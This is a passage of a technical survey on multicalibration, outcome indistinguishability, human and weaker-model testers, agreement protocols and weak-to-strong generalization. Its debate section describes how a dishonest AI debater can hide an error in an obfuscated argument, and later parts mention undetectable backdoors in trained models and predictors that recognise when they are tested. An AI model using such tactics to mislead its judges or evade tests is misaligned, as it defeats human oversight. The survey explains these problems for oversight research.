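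If multicalibration holds only to within ε in each piece, a function's accuracy on a hardcore set can exceed 50% by roughly ε divided by the rarer outcome's share of the piece. With ε = 0.005, accuracy can reach about 51% in a piece where the two outcomes are split 50/50, and about 60% where they are split 95/5. More uneven pieces therefore need a smaller ε to keep the same limit on accuracy.

Holenstein's 2δ bound follows from adding up the pieces. In the example, guessing the more common outcome in each piece is wrong for 20 + 150 + 30 = 200 applicants, or 20% of the inputs, and the hardcore sets together contain 40%. This guessing strategy combines functions from the class. If every such combination is wrong on at least a share δ of all inputs, the rarer outcomes make up at least a share δ of the inputs, and the hardcore sets together contain at least 2δ.

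The number of pieces is of order 1/ε, and a circuit of size polynomial in 1/ε can find which piece an input belongs to. Reingold and colleagues had earlier split the inputs in a similar way, but their method could produce exponentially many pieces. Multicalibration algorithms avoid this by merging pieces as well as splitting them. The guarantee doesn't cover pieces smaller than a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.1% of all inputs and there are ten pieces, the uncovered pieces together hold at most 1% of the inputs.

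### A map of what the class can predict

The pieces show where the class can and can't predict the outcomes. Under the hidden rule, predictor A puts every input in a single 50% piece, and the hardcore set is the whole domain. If some function in the class computes the rule exactly, nearly all inputs in each sizeable piece must have the same outcome, and the hardcore sets are nearly empty.

Anyone who can run the predictor can see which piece an applicant belongs to, but no function in the class can pick out the 40 hard cases in the 95% piece. Only half of those 40 people repaid, so a function that selected them would reveal that the forecast is off by 45 percentage points for that group. The map shows how often the best guess fails in each piece, but not which applicants it fails for.

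Casacuberta and colleagues use the same pieces to strengthen the dense model theorem. Within a piece, the tests in the class can't distinguish people who repaid from people who didn't, so we can imitate a random applicant who didn't repay by using only applicants who did. Of the 440 who didn't repay, 270 are in the 10% piece, 150 in the 50% piece and 20 in the 95% piece. We choose a piece at random in proportion to these counts, then pick a random person in it who repaid. The original theorem needed an assumption about how common the imitated set is, as measured by the tests, but this version works for any two sets that don't overlap.

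### A cheaper route to one hardcore set

In their work on global calibration, Casacuberta and colleagues show that calibration over the whole population and a weighted form of multiaccuracy are enough to obtain a single hardcore set of the best possible size, without full multicalibration. They assume hardness against combinations of O(1/(ε²δ²)) functions from the class, compared with O(1/(ε¹²δ⁶)) for the proof that uses multicalibration. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 10⁴ functions instead of 10¹⁸, ignoring constants. The 2024 paper also gave the lower figure for multicalibration, but according to the later paper this appears to be a mistake.

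Giving each input a weight, instead of choosing a set, shows how the two conditions work together. An input gets weight 1 if the predictor gave its actual outcome the lower probability. Any other input gets the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x), divided by the larger. In the 95% piece, each person who repaid has weight 0.05/0.95 = 1/19, so the 380 who repaid have the same total weight as the 20 who didn't.

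Let c(x) be 1 when a function guesses yes and −1 when it guesses no. Its right guesses minus its wrong ones, counted by weight, average

E[c(x) × (y − p(x)) / max(p(x), 1 − p(x))].

This is the multiaccuracy error with extra weight on forecasts near 1/2. If it is small, the function does little better than a coin flip on the weighted inputs. Calibration then sets their total weight at twice the number of errors made by guessing the more likely outcome everywhere, which gives 2δ.

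Errors in different pieces can still cancel. A function might be right on 60% of the hard cases in one piece and 40% in another of equal weight. The combined set would be hardcore, but the sets in the separate pieces would not, so this less demanding method doesn't produce the map.

### Networks and entropy

Graph theory has a similar series of conditions. Multiaccuracy corresponds to Frieze and Kannan's lemma, which approximates the number of friendships between any two groups of people. Szemerédi's *regularity lemma* gives more detail by dividing the people into parts of equal size so that, for nearly all pairs of parts, friendships are spread evenly. In such a pair, any sizeable subset of one part and any sizeable subset of the other have about the same friendship rate as the two whole parts.

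Dwork, Lee, Lin and Tankala showed in 2023 that Szemerédi's condition corresponds to *strict multicalibration*, as Casacuberta and colleagues reported in 2024. Ordinary multicalibration corresponds to a new condition between those of the two lemmas. In ordinary multicalibration, the tester chooses one group and adds up the prediction errors on it over all the prediction values, while in the strict version the tester may choose a different group for each value.

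The strict version can require a very large number of parts. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2026) gives the bound on the number of parts in Szemerédi's lemma as a tower of 2s whose height is polynomial in 1/γ, where γ is the tolerance. A tower of height five is already 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, compared with the 25 pairs of groups in Frieze and Kannan's lemma at a tolerance of 0.1.

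Another result concerns *pseudoentropy*, the uncertainty that outcomes appear to have when examined only with a limited class of tests. Even if a rule fixes every loan outcome, so that nothing is uncertain once the input is known, tests in the class cannot distinguish the outcomes, within the tolerance, from draws made with the forecast probabilities of 95%, 50% and 10%. Such draws have an average entropy of about 0.56 bits per applicant, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. Up to the tolerance, no predictor in a suitable class can achieve a log loss below 0.56 bits or, for yes/no guesses, an error rate below 20%.

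According to *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala, 2026), Lunjia Hu and Salil Vadhan extended this idea to collections of loss functions. A single predictor, not much more complex than the class, can establish such limits for every loss in a collection, and it nearly reaches them. Calibrated multiaccuracy is also enough for this result.

### More than two outcomes

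Gopalan and colleagues measure a rule's hardness by the least noise needed to hide it from the class. In the loan example, if we replace the 600 outcomes outside the hardcore sets with coin flips, the class can't distinguish the full set of 1,000 outcomes from coin flips. About half of the replacements differ from the original outcomes, so about 30% of the records change. Hiding a rule that the class can compute exactly would require changing 50%.

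Their approach also explains the factor of 2 in Holenstein's bound. The *hinge loss* of a weighted sum c(x) of functions in the class is the average of max(0, 1 − y × c(x)), where y is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, apart from a small penalty for large weights, the lowest hinge loss of any such sum equals the share of inputs in the largest hardcore set.

We can turn c(x) into a guess by clipping it to [−1, 1] and guessing yes with probability (1 + c(x))/2, using the clipped value. The guess is wrong with probability at most half the hinge loss. So if every such guess is wrong with probability at least δ, the hinge loss is at least 2δ, and the share of inputs in the hardcore set is also at least 2δ.

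With more than two possible outcomes, hardness no longer guarantees a hardcore set. Suppose every patient has one of three infections. A simple procedure always rules out one of the two wrong answers, but nothing in the class helps to choose between the remaining two, so the best guess is wrong half the time. A hardcore set would be a set of patients whose infections no test in the class can distinguish from uniformly random choices among the three. No such set exists, because the procedure works on every patient.

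A different guarantee still holds. If every suitable combination of functions is wrong on at least a fraction δ of the inputs and there are k possible outcomes, then there is a false record that no function in the class can distinguish from the real one, even though the two differ on at least about kδ/(k − 1) of the inputs. For δ = 20%, this is 40% with two outcomes, 30% with three and 22% with ten. In the loan example, someone could reverse the recorded outcomes of all 400 hard cases without any function in the class detecting the change.

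### Predictors that pass tests larger than themselves

The predictor given by the regularity lemma may need to be about 1/(4ε²) times as large as the tests it passes. Dwork and Tankala show in their 2026 paper, which supersedes *Supersimulators*, that a predictor can also be far smaller than the tests it passes, and they call such a predictor a *supersimulator*. For every rule g on n-bit inputs, there is a size s, polynomial in n, and a predictor of at most s gates against which no distinguisher of up to s¹⁰⁰ gates has an advantage above 1/10.

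This result was already implicit in the construction for outcome indistinguishability with code access, where distinguishers must be larger than the predictor to read its code. The method builds a stand-in h step by step, as in the regularity lemma, but the permitted tests grow with h. After each correction, s increases to the new size of h, and the next search covers all tests of up to s¹⁰⁰ gates.

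Each correction still brings h closer to g, however large the test is. In their 2025 version, Dwork and Tankala calculate that the process stops after at most 1/(3ε²) corrections. At that point, no test of up to s¹⁰⁰ gates detects an error above the tolerance.

Extra computing power can produce a large gain in accuracy only a few times. Between these gains, more computing power helps very little over long ranges of sizes, and a supersimulator lies at the lower end of such a range. The argument that large neural networks are usually multicalibrated rests on a similar idea.

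### Why the earlier lower bounds do not apply

Three earlier arguments seemed to show that a stand-in must be larger than its tests. In two of them, Trevisan and colleagues gave a hard rule for every size s, but they chose the rule after fixing s. In one version, the rule comes from a family of polynomials whose degree grows with s.

Dwork and Tankala instead fix the rule first and let s depend on it. Suppose that, for some rule on 100-bit inputs, no predictor of a million gates passes every test. In the polynomial example, a circuit of roughly a hundred million gates, ignoring logarithmic factors, computes the rule exactly, so a predictor of that size can reproduce the rule and pass every test.

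The third argument, by Chen, Chung and Liao, covers stand-ins that use the tests only as black boxes. Such a stand-in must use on the order of 1/ε² tests, so if the tests are all the same size, it is larger than any one of them. A supersimulator also contains tests, but they come from earlier rounds and are much smaller than the ones it finally passes.

The drawback is that s can be very large. Each correction can raise the size to its hundredth power, and Dwork and Tankala give a range from n to n raised to the power 10³⁰⁰. The upper end is still polynomial, because the exponent doesn't depend on n. But unless the inputs are longer than about 10³⁰³ bits, it is no smaller than a complete table of the rule, which has 2ⁿ entries.

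The numbers become usable with a more modest goal, such as letting the tests be up to ten times as large as the predictor and setting ε to 0.25. At most five corrections are then needed, and each multiplies the predictor's size by about 11. Starting from a limit of 1,000 gates, the predictor needs at most about 161 million gates, not counting those for the additions. This holds for every rule on 100-bit inputs, including rules that can hardly be stored in anything smaller than a table of 10³⁰ entries. However, the tolerance is loose, since a test must guess a balanced rule correctly 75% of the time to reach it against a constant forecast of 1/2.

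A test larger than the predictor can run a copy of it and, with enough extra gates, check its calibration within groups. A supersimulator passes such tests, so it is multicalibrated if its forecasts are suitably rounded. If the tests are large enough to run q copies, a predictor that passes them also passes tests that query it q times.

### Testing properties of a rule

Dwork and Tankala use supersimulators to study which properties of an unknown rule a small circuit can test from a few random examples. One such property is that at most 10% of the outcomes are yes. The tester must usually accept a rule that has the property and usually reject one that differs from every such rule on more than a given share of inputs.

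They prove that every property with an efficient test of this kind is close to one that depends only on average outcomes. A small circuit can divide the inputs into pieces, and the average outcomes in those pieces together determine whether the rule has the nearby property.

The proof replaces the unknown rule with a stand-in, and the tester with a simpler tester that must give nearly the same results on every such stand-in. The stand-ins therefore serve as tests of the simpler tester. But the simpler tester must also be unable to distinguish a stand-in from the unknown rule, so the stand-in may be slightly larger than that tester. The ordinary regularity lemma doesn't cover tests larger than the object they examine, but a supersimulator does.

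### What a pass against larger testers shows

A predictor need not be powerful, or have learned the rule, to pass tests run with far more computing power than its own. Suppose no polynomial-size circuit can approximate g. A polynomial-size predictor can still pass all tests of up to s¹⁰⁰ gates at ε = 1/10, although its forecasts are far from g. The larger tests don't detect the error because their extra computing power barely helps them approximate g.

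Predictor A was already an example of this for a rule that no tester can tell apart from coin flips. Supersimulators extend it to all rules, including those that simple procedures can partly predict. The tolerance of 1/10 also leaves small groups unprotected, as in the wet-season example.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a supersimulator of a size chosen in advance. If a tester fixes both the predictor's size and the size of the tests, there are rules for which every predictor of that size fails some test. Passing can then be evidence of computing power, provided the tester knows that the rule is hard in this sense. In the clique-counting example, where ε is much smaller, a supersimulator that passes all the tests must be large enough to count the cliques.

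## People and weaker models as testers, 2022 to 2026

The test classes so far have been mathematical objects, such as all circuits of up to a million gates. In practice the testers are often people, or AI models weaker than the one they are checking. A guarantee against a class of circuits protects these testers only if the class contains every test they could run.

### Modelling a person as a test class

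A person can be modelled as a circuit of limited size. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) suggest this in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* for experts with "bounded rationality", Herbert Simon's term for reasoning with limited time and mental capacity. Suppose the class contains every function of the medical records that a doctor could compute. If the doctor's judgement still predicts something about outcomes that no function in the class predicts, the doctor must have information that isn't in the records. The size is hard to choose because nobody knows how many gates correspond to a doctor, and the number rises when the doctor uses a spreadsheet or an AI model. An AI model, for instance, found the weakness in HAWK that expert reviewers had missed.

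Another approach limits how many questions the person may put to the predictor. This suits an auditor who has a week to examine a program. Query access can also let a weak tester check answers that it could never compute, as in the clique-counting example. But a limit of 50 questions doesn't determine how strong the test is, because an auditor who has learned where such programs tend to fail may find an error with only five, while a newcomer may use all 50 on cases that the program gets right.

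The tests can also be judgements that particular people made on particular cases, which avoids any assumption about how people think. These records cover only past cases and go out of date. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI models with unusually accurate human "superforecasters", last collected the humans' forecasts in 2024. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* warns that the comparison therefore relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. People also differ, so one doctor's record can't represent the whole profession.

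### Testing whether doctors add information

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Hospitals also have a standard risk score for such patients, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine items such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The study treated each admission as a prediction of a bad outcome, defined as needing urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or returning within 30 days of going home. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome.

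| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Bad outcomes admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score looks at least as good as the doctors, but the doctors could still know something it leaves out, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners. To test this, Alur and colleagues paired patients with identical values on all nine items and randomly swapped the doctors' decisions within pairs. If the decisions depended on nothing relevant beyond the nine items, swapping should not make them less accurate on average.

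In 500 such pairs, a swap would have added errors in 21, removed errors in 2, and left the number of errors unchanged in the rest. If each of those 23 changes were a coin flip, a result this favourable to the doctors would occur about three times in 100,000. The finding applies to every algorithm that reads only those nine items, because no function can give different answers for identical inputs.

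However, the method needs identical patients, and these are scarce. In a sample of 2,893 of the patients, the nine items produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of members, too few to show which kinds of patients benefit from a doctor's opinion.

### Cases that no permitted algorithm can separate

Alur, Raghavan and Shah therefore replaced identical patients with patients that a limited class of algorithms can't tell apart. A set S of inputs is *α-indistinguishable* if every function f in the class satisfies

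|Cov(f(x), y | x in S)| ≤ α.

The covariance, Cov, measures how far f(x) and the outcome y rise and fall together. A multicalibrated predictor supplies such sets, because they are the pieces of the previous section, each containing the inputs that share a forecast. The next step is to check whether the doctor's judgement d still has a covariance with the outcome inside a piece. If it does, Alur and colleagues prove that a simple forecast based on d alone beats every function in the class on that piece:

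error using d + 4 × Cov(d, y)² ≤ error of f + 2α,

where both errors are mean squared errors.

Suppose half the patients in a piece have a bad outcome, and the doctor admits 70% of them and 30% of the others. The covariance between admission and a bad outcome is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.1. Without the doctor, the best forecast is 50% for everyone, with a mean squared error of 0.25. Forecasting 70% for patients the doctor admits and 30% for the rest lowers the error to 0.21, which matches the guaranteed gain of 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. Checking whether a patient was admitted and had a bad outcome also serves as a distinguisher with an advantage of 0.1, because this is true of 35% of real cases in the piece and 25% of cases simulated from the 50% forecast.

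A large covariance also shows that no function in the class can reproduce the doctor's contribution. For classes of yes/no functions, if some function in the class accounted for everything d reveals about the outcome within a piece, the covariance in that piece would be at most √(α/2). With α = 0.005 this limit is 0.05, so a covariance of 0.1 would rule out such a function.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, applied the method to the bleeding patients. Their class contained all decision trees with at most three successive questions about the nine items and the score. The resulting predictor divided patients into seven pieces. Among 724 test patients, the doctors' decisions still correlated with outcomes within pieces. But adding those decisions to the forecasts lowered the mean squared error over all patients from 0.1442 to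 0.1362, which was not a statistically significant change.

Doctors' opinions may be more useful if hospitals seek them selectively. One policy in the study consults the doctor only for patients in one piece and automates the other 86% of decisions. It admits 53.6% of the patients who turn out not to need admission, while doctors admit 77.0%. But it admits only 97.4% of patients with bad outcomes, below the 99% minimum in clinical guidelines.

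*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* shows that people can distinguish cases that algorithms treat alike, even without extra information. Three radiologists and eight leading algorithms checked 500 chest X-rays for collapsed lungs, and neither group was clearly better overall. All eight algorithms predicted a collapsed lung on 148 of the X-rays (29.6%). Among the patients in this group without one, the radiologists correctly answered no for 43%, 48% and 19%, though they also missed between 7% and 27% of the collapsed lungs. They saw only the X-rays, so they must have interpreted the images in a way that none of the eight algorithms did, though another algorithm might. The study also took the majority vote of five other radiologists as the truth, so it can't detect mistakes that radiologists tend to share.

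Doctors may also ignore a predictor for some patients, and different doctors may ignore it for different patients. If simple rules describe when doctors follow the predictor, those rules can be added to the class for which it is multicalibrated. Then, on the patients in a piece for whom a doctor follows the predictor, the predictor's squared error exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most 6α divided by the share of the piece's patients for whom the doctor follows it. If α = 0.001 and the doctor follows the predictor for a fifth of the patients in the piece, the excess is at most 0.03.

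### Reconciling two predictors

A person or a weaker model that forecasts every case can test a stronger predictor by disagreeing with it. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows that if two predictors disagree often enough, the data refute at least one of them and can be used to improve it.

For example, predictor f gives 200 of 1,000 loan applicants a 70% chance of repaying, and predictor g gives the same 200 people 40%. If 90 of them repay, the repayment rate is 45%, so f is 25 points too high and g is 5 points too low. Lowering f's forecasts for this group by 25 points reduces its mean squared error across all 1,000 applicants by 0.2 × 0.25² = 0.0125, and the two predictors then differ by 5 points on this group.

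In general, suppose f and g differ by more than ε on at least a share α of all cases. Split these cases into those where f is higher and those where g is higher. One of the two groups contains at least α/2 of all cases, and the average forecasts on it differ by more than ε. At least one predictor's average is then ε/2 or more away from the observed rate. Correcting it lowers its squared error by at least

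α/2 × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

The procedure repeats this until the predictors differ by more than ε on less than a fraction α of cases. Allowing for rounding, the number of corrections is at most 16/(αε²) times the sum of the two initial errors. If both errors are 0.2 and α = ε = 0.1, that is 6,400 corrections. The amount of fresh data needed is of order 1/(α³ε²), or 100,000 cases in this example, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This amount doesn't depend on how complicated the predictors are.

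Sandroni's theorem, under which uninformed forecasters can pass, applies only to tests of one forecaster at a time. Roth and colleagues cite two papers from 2008, by Al-Najjar and Weinstein and by Feinberg and Stewart, whose tests can distinguish a truthful forecaster from an uninformed one when both are present.

In the hidden-rule example, how much predictor A improves depends on the second predictor. A always gives 1/2, so if it is compared with another predictor that always gives 1/2, the two agree and nothing improves. If A is compared with B, which is always right, they disagree on every case. The first correction changes A's forecast to 0 wherever B gives 0, which lowers A's error from 0.25 to 0.125. The second changes it to 1 wherever B gives 1, which lowers the error to 0. But the corrected A has to run B to produce its forecasts, so A's owner still can't make them without B.

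Roth and colleagues state that the procedure guarantees agreement but not truth. After it runs, the two predictors still disagree about a small share of people, few enough that an institution could refer their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast is more favourable to the person.

### Agreement through conversation

Reconciliation assumes that both parties can run both predictors on the same records, but a doctor can't hand over everything she learned from examining a patient. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people with the same prior beliefs can't knowingly hold different probabilities for the same event, even if they have seen different evidence. In 2005 Scott Aaronson showed that they can come close to agreement after a limited number of messages. Real doctors and models aren't perfectly rational, so in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*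 (2024), Collina, Goel and colleagues looked for a weaker condition than perfect rationality.

In their protocol, a model and a doctor discuss one case each day. The model states a probability, the doctor replies with another, and they take turns until two successive probabilities differ by less than ε. Then both learn the outcome. Their condition, *conversation calibration*, requires that in each round, among the days on which one party has just said v′ and the other replies v, a fraction v of the outcomes are yes. In practice, similar values of v′ count as one, and small errors are allowed. The condition does not depend on anything said earlier in the conversation, so it is much easier to meet than full rationality.

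Suppose that for many patients the model predicts 60% and the doctor replies with 30%. If the doctor is conversation-calibrated, 30% of those patients have the outcome, so the doctor's prediction has a mean squared error of 0.21 and the model's has 0.30. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the gap between the two predictions. Replies that differ from the previous prediction by at least ε therefore lower the mean squared error on those days by at least ε².

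This limits the length of the conversations. As long as more than a share δ of days remain unsettled, each round lowers the average error over all days by at least ε²δ. The error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so on all but a share δ of days, the parties agree within

1/(ε²δ) rounds.

With ε = δ = 0.1, that is 1,000 rounds, or 200 if the initial error is 0.2. Collina and colleagues give a limit of 2/(ε²δ) rounds for a long but finite series of days, to allow for calibration errors. If the parties only recommend actions, and stop when each considers the other's recommendation nearly as good as its own, the limit drops to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds. This version requires calibration for each pair of recommended actions.

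Collina and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that makes any model conversation-calibrated, regardless of who converses with it. The algorithm may need a very long time to learn, since the number of days they show to be sufficient is of order 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is a billion for ε = δ = 0.1, ignoring constants. The doctor must also be calibrated, and no algorithm can ensure that. A doctor who moves halfway towards the model's prediction may undo the improvement from the previous round.

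When both parties meet the condition, the agreed forecast is at least as accurate as either party's first one, apart from small calibration errors, and longer conversations bring larger gains. But the agreed forecast can still be much less accurate than one based on their combined evidence. Suppose the doctor sees one fair coin toss, the model sees another, and the outcome is yes if the two tosses differ. Each forecasts 50%, both are perfectly calibrated, and they agree immediately, even though the two tosses together determine the outcome.

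*Collaborative Prediction* (2025) shows that when two perfectly rational parties with the same prior beliefs agree, their forecast is at least as accurate as the best linear function of everything either has seen. The coin example is consistent with this because no weighted sum of the two tosses predicts the outcome better than a constant forecast of 50%.

Agreement about actions can fail in the same way. Suppose two people each see one random digit, and the last digit of their sum opens a safe. Each considers all ten codes equally likely. If opening the safe with code 0 brings a slightly larger reward, both recommend 0 from the start and never change, although they succeed only one time in ten. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) proves a general result of this kind by constructing games in which perfect communication would earn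 nearly the full reward, but the players settle immediately and permanently on a poor action.

Naming only an action also hides how confident each party is, since someone who is 51% sure and someone who is 99% sure may recommend the same action. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) extends conversation calibration to agents that send each other a probability for every possible action. Sending probabilities wouldn't help in the safe example, because each person would report 10% for every code.

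### Prover–estimator debate

The parties in these protocols cooperate. In AI safety research, *debate* is a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work people can't check directly. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person judges the result. In a recursive debate, one side divides its claim into simpler subclaims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until a person can check the remaining subclaim.

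A dishonest debater can exploit this with an *obfuscated argument*, which contains an error that nobody can find. Suppose the debater claims that a large number has no prime factors in a certain range, and splits the range into 1,000 intervals, with one subclaim for each. If the number has exactly one prime factor in the range, exactly one subclaim is false. To win, the honest opponent must find that interval, which may be as hard as factoring the number, while the dishonest debater only has to list the subclaims.

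In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), the *prover* still divides the claim into subclaims, but its opponent, the *estimator*, only gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then has to challenge one of these estimates, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the factoring example, the estimator can give every subclaim 99.9%, which implies one false subclaim on average and so is consistent with the main claim being false. The prover could benefit from a challenge only if it knew where the factor is, which it doesn't.

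The estimator therefore needs only probabilities that the prover can't efficiently show to be wrong, not knowledge of which subclaims are true. It acts as the predictor, and the prover acts as the distinguisher. As in the regularity lemma, finding such probabilities can take far less computation than finding the truth. But a predictor generally needs computing power comparable to that of its tests, so a person could hardly act as the estimator against a much stronger prover. The person instead judges the simple subclaim at the end.

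Suppose an honest prover correctly claims that the number has no factors in the range. All 1,000 subclaims are then true, and the estimator again gives each of them 99.9%. Each estimate is wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point, too little for a debate about one subclaim to reveal. But if the estimator treats the subclaims as independent, it gives a probability of only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, that all of them are true, so the honest prover can't win even though it is right.

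The result therefore assumes *stability*, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the main claim. The argument about factors is unstable. An argument that at least 900 of a machine's 1,000 parts work is much more stable if almost all of them do work. Lowering each part's probability of working from 100% to 99.9% reduces the expected number of working parts only from 1,000 to 999. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under the stability assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. If a true claim has no stable argument, the honest debater may be unable to establish it. No one knows whether most important questions have stable arguments.

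### Strong models with weak teachers

A weaker model can also act as a teacher, by labelling the examples on which a stronger model trains. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI found that strong language models trained in this way often outperformed their teachers, an effect known as *weak-to-strong generalization*. Part of the explanation is geometric. Let w be the teacher's forecasts, and let the student s be the closest match to w, in squared distance, among the predictors that the student can represent. If these predictors form a convex set that contains the true probabilities p*, then

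E[(s − p*)²] ≤ E[(w − p*)²] − E[(w − s)²].

The student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. Suppose the true probability for a group of patients is 80%, and the teacher predicts 90% for half of them and 50% for the other half, with no pattern that the student can represent. The student predicts the average, 70%, for everyone. The teacher's mean squared error is 0.05, the student's is 0.01, and the mean squared difference between their predictions is 0.04. The student has removed the teacher's random errors but kept its bias of 10 points, and it would have kept the random errors too if it were flexible enough to reproduce every label.

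*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends this result from squared error to a loss based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. It also proves upper and lower bounds on the student's error and calibration error. These bounds imply that the teacher should be accurate and well calibrated, and that fitting the student too closely to the teacher's labels can make it copy the teacher's mistakes.

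*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) finds a similar danger by tracking the training of a small neural network that has a linear network as its teacher. With plenty of data, the student corrects many of the teacher's wrong labels early on, but further training can make it worse again. With little data, the student fits the teacher's labels closely, and whether this does harm depends on how many examples it has. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) instead compares the two models' internal representations of the data. It measures how far the student falls short of its potential by the part of the correct labels that the student could learn but the teacher could not.

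All these results need a teacher whose labels contain some information about the truth. If predictor A provides the labels in the hidden-rule example, every label is 1/2, and a student that matches them perfectly makes the same predictions as A, even if the student could have computed the rule.

### Human forecasters against bots

People may no longer be better testers than AI on forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the forecasting platform Metaculus with AI bots on the same questions. The professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. This is a statistical tie, since two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time by chance. The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026.

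The result depends on who represents each side. Four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

A tie in average scores doesn't show that the bots' and professionals' forecasts contain the same information. The radiologists and algorithms also performed about equally well overall, yet the radiologists could correct some of the algorithms' answers. The same method would work here. Researchers could take the questions to which the bots give similar probabilities and check whether the professionals' forecasts still predict which events happen.

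## Errors that passing the tests does not rule out

Outcome indistinguishability compares averages over cases from a single distribution and requires a recorded outcome for each case. A predictor that passes may still be far from the true probabilities p*, and tests with better records may later show this. Other errors go undetected because they are rare, because conditions change after the test, because nobody can check the true outcome, or because the predictor can recognize when it is being tested.

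### Rare cases

Suppose a survival predictor gives the right probability to every patient except the 0.5% with a rare disease. These patients all die within five years, but the predictor gives each a 100% chance of surviving that long. Real and simulated outcomes differ on only 0.5% of cases, so no distinguisher can have an advantage above 0.005. At ε = 0.01 the predictor passes every test, even one with unlimited computing power. Yet among 20,000 patients, 100 get a completely wrong forecast. The logical induction criterion similarly allows some errors, since a logical inductor may lose finite sums to its traders.

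The simplest repair is a smaller ε, but this takes more data. Dwork and colleagues calculate that checking a predictor against N distinguishers takes about log(N/δ)/ε² recorded cases, where δ is the permitted chance of a wrong verdict. Building a predictor takes about log(N/(δε))/ε⁴ cases if every correction uses fresh data. For a million distinguishers and δ = 1%, ignoring constants, this gives:

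| ε | Cases to check a predictor | Cases to build one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 184,000 | 2.3 billion |
| 0.001 | 18 million | 25 trillion |
| 0.0001 | 1.8 billion | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ |

Noarov and Roth's method reduces the resources needed to build a predictor to roughly those needed to check one, but making ε ten times smaller still takes a hundred times as much data.

A tester who knows which group to examine needs far fewer cases. Detecting an error of 0.1 among the patients with the rare disease requires ε = 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005, for which the formula for checking gives 74 million cases. Comparing forecasts with outcomes within the group instead takes about 1,800 of these patients. A random sample of 370,000 people contains that many, and a specialist clinic could supply them directly.

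This doesn't work if nobody can describe the group in advance. If a random sample of n cases contains no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb. Showing that errors occur less than once in a million cases therefore takes about three million cases without an error. Deliberately searching for failures can be quicker, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some trained models can have defects that no efficient test finds.

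Rare errors matter most when they cause large losses. In the guarantees for decisions, ε is a fraction of the largest possible loss. If the worst mistake causes 1,000 times the loss of an ordinary one, ε = 0.01 allows an average excess loss per case of up to ten ordinary mistakes. Limiting the excess to a tenth of an ordinary mistake requires ε = 0.0001.

### New situations

In one hospital, 80% of patients are under 65. Of these, 90% survive, compared with 50% of the older patients. A predictor that gives everyone an 82% chance of survival is calibrated there. In a second hospital, each age group has the same survival rate, but only 20% of patients are under 65. Overall, 58% of patients survive, so the forecast is 24 points too high.

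Statisticians often handle such changes with *propensity scoring*. They estimate how much more or less common each kind of patient is in the new population, and weight the old records accordingly. Here younger patients get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 and older ones get 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted survival rate in the old records is then 58%, the correct rate for the new population. The method requires data about the new population's patients, and a new set of weights for every population.

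Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, showed that a single predictor can serve many populations without this step. Let w(x) be the weight of input x. If each input has the same true probability in both populations, then

E_new[y − p(x)] = E_old[w(x) × (y − p(x))].

Multiaccuracy limits the right-hand side, with w as the test. Tests may not exceed 1, so w must be divided by its largest value, here 4. If the class contains w/4 and ε is 0.01, the average forecast in the second hospital is wrong by at most 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. The constant forecast of 82% fails this test in the first hospital, because its weighted error is 0.24/4 = 0.06. The designers can therefore correct it before they know about the second hospital.

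Kim and colleagues stated their result for multicalibration, but *HappyMap* (2023) points out that multiaccuracy is enough. If the class does not contain the true weights, the predictor's estimate is still about as accurate as propensity scoring with the best weights in the class. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) cites experiments in which multicalibrated predictors matched propensity scoring and often beat it, overall and within subgroups. *Multi-CATE* (2024) extends the approach to estimating how much a treatment helps different kinds of people.

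The guarantee weakens as the weights grow. If patients with the rare disease go from 0.5% of the population to half of it, their weight is 100. The permitted error at ε = 0.01 is 100 × 0.01 = 1, which is no guarantee. Weighting can't account for inputs that never occur in the old population. It also doesn't help if the true probabilities change, for example because a new drug improves survival among the same kinds of patients.

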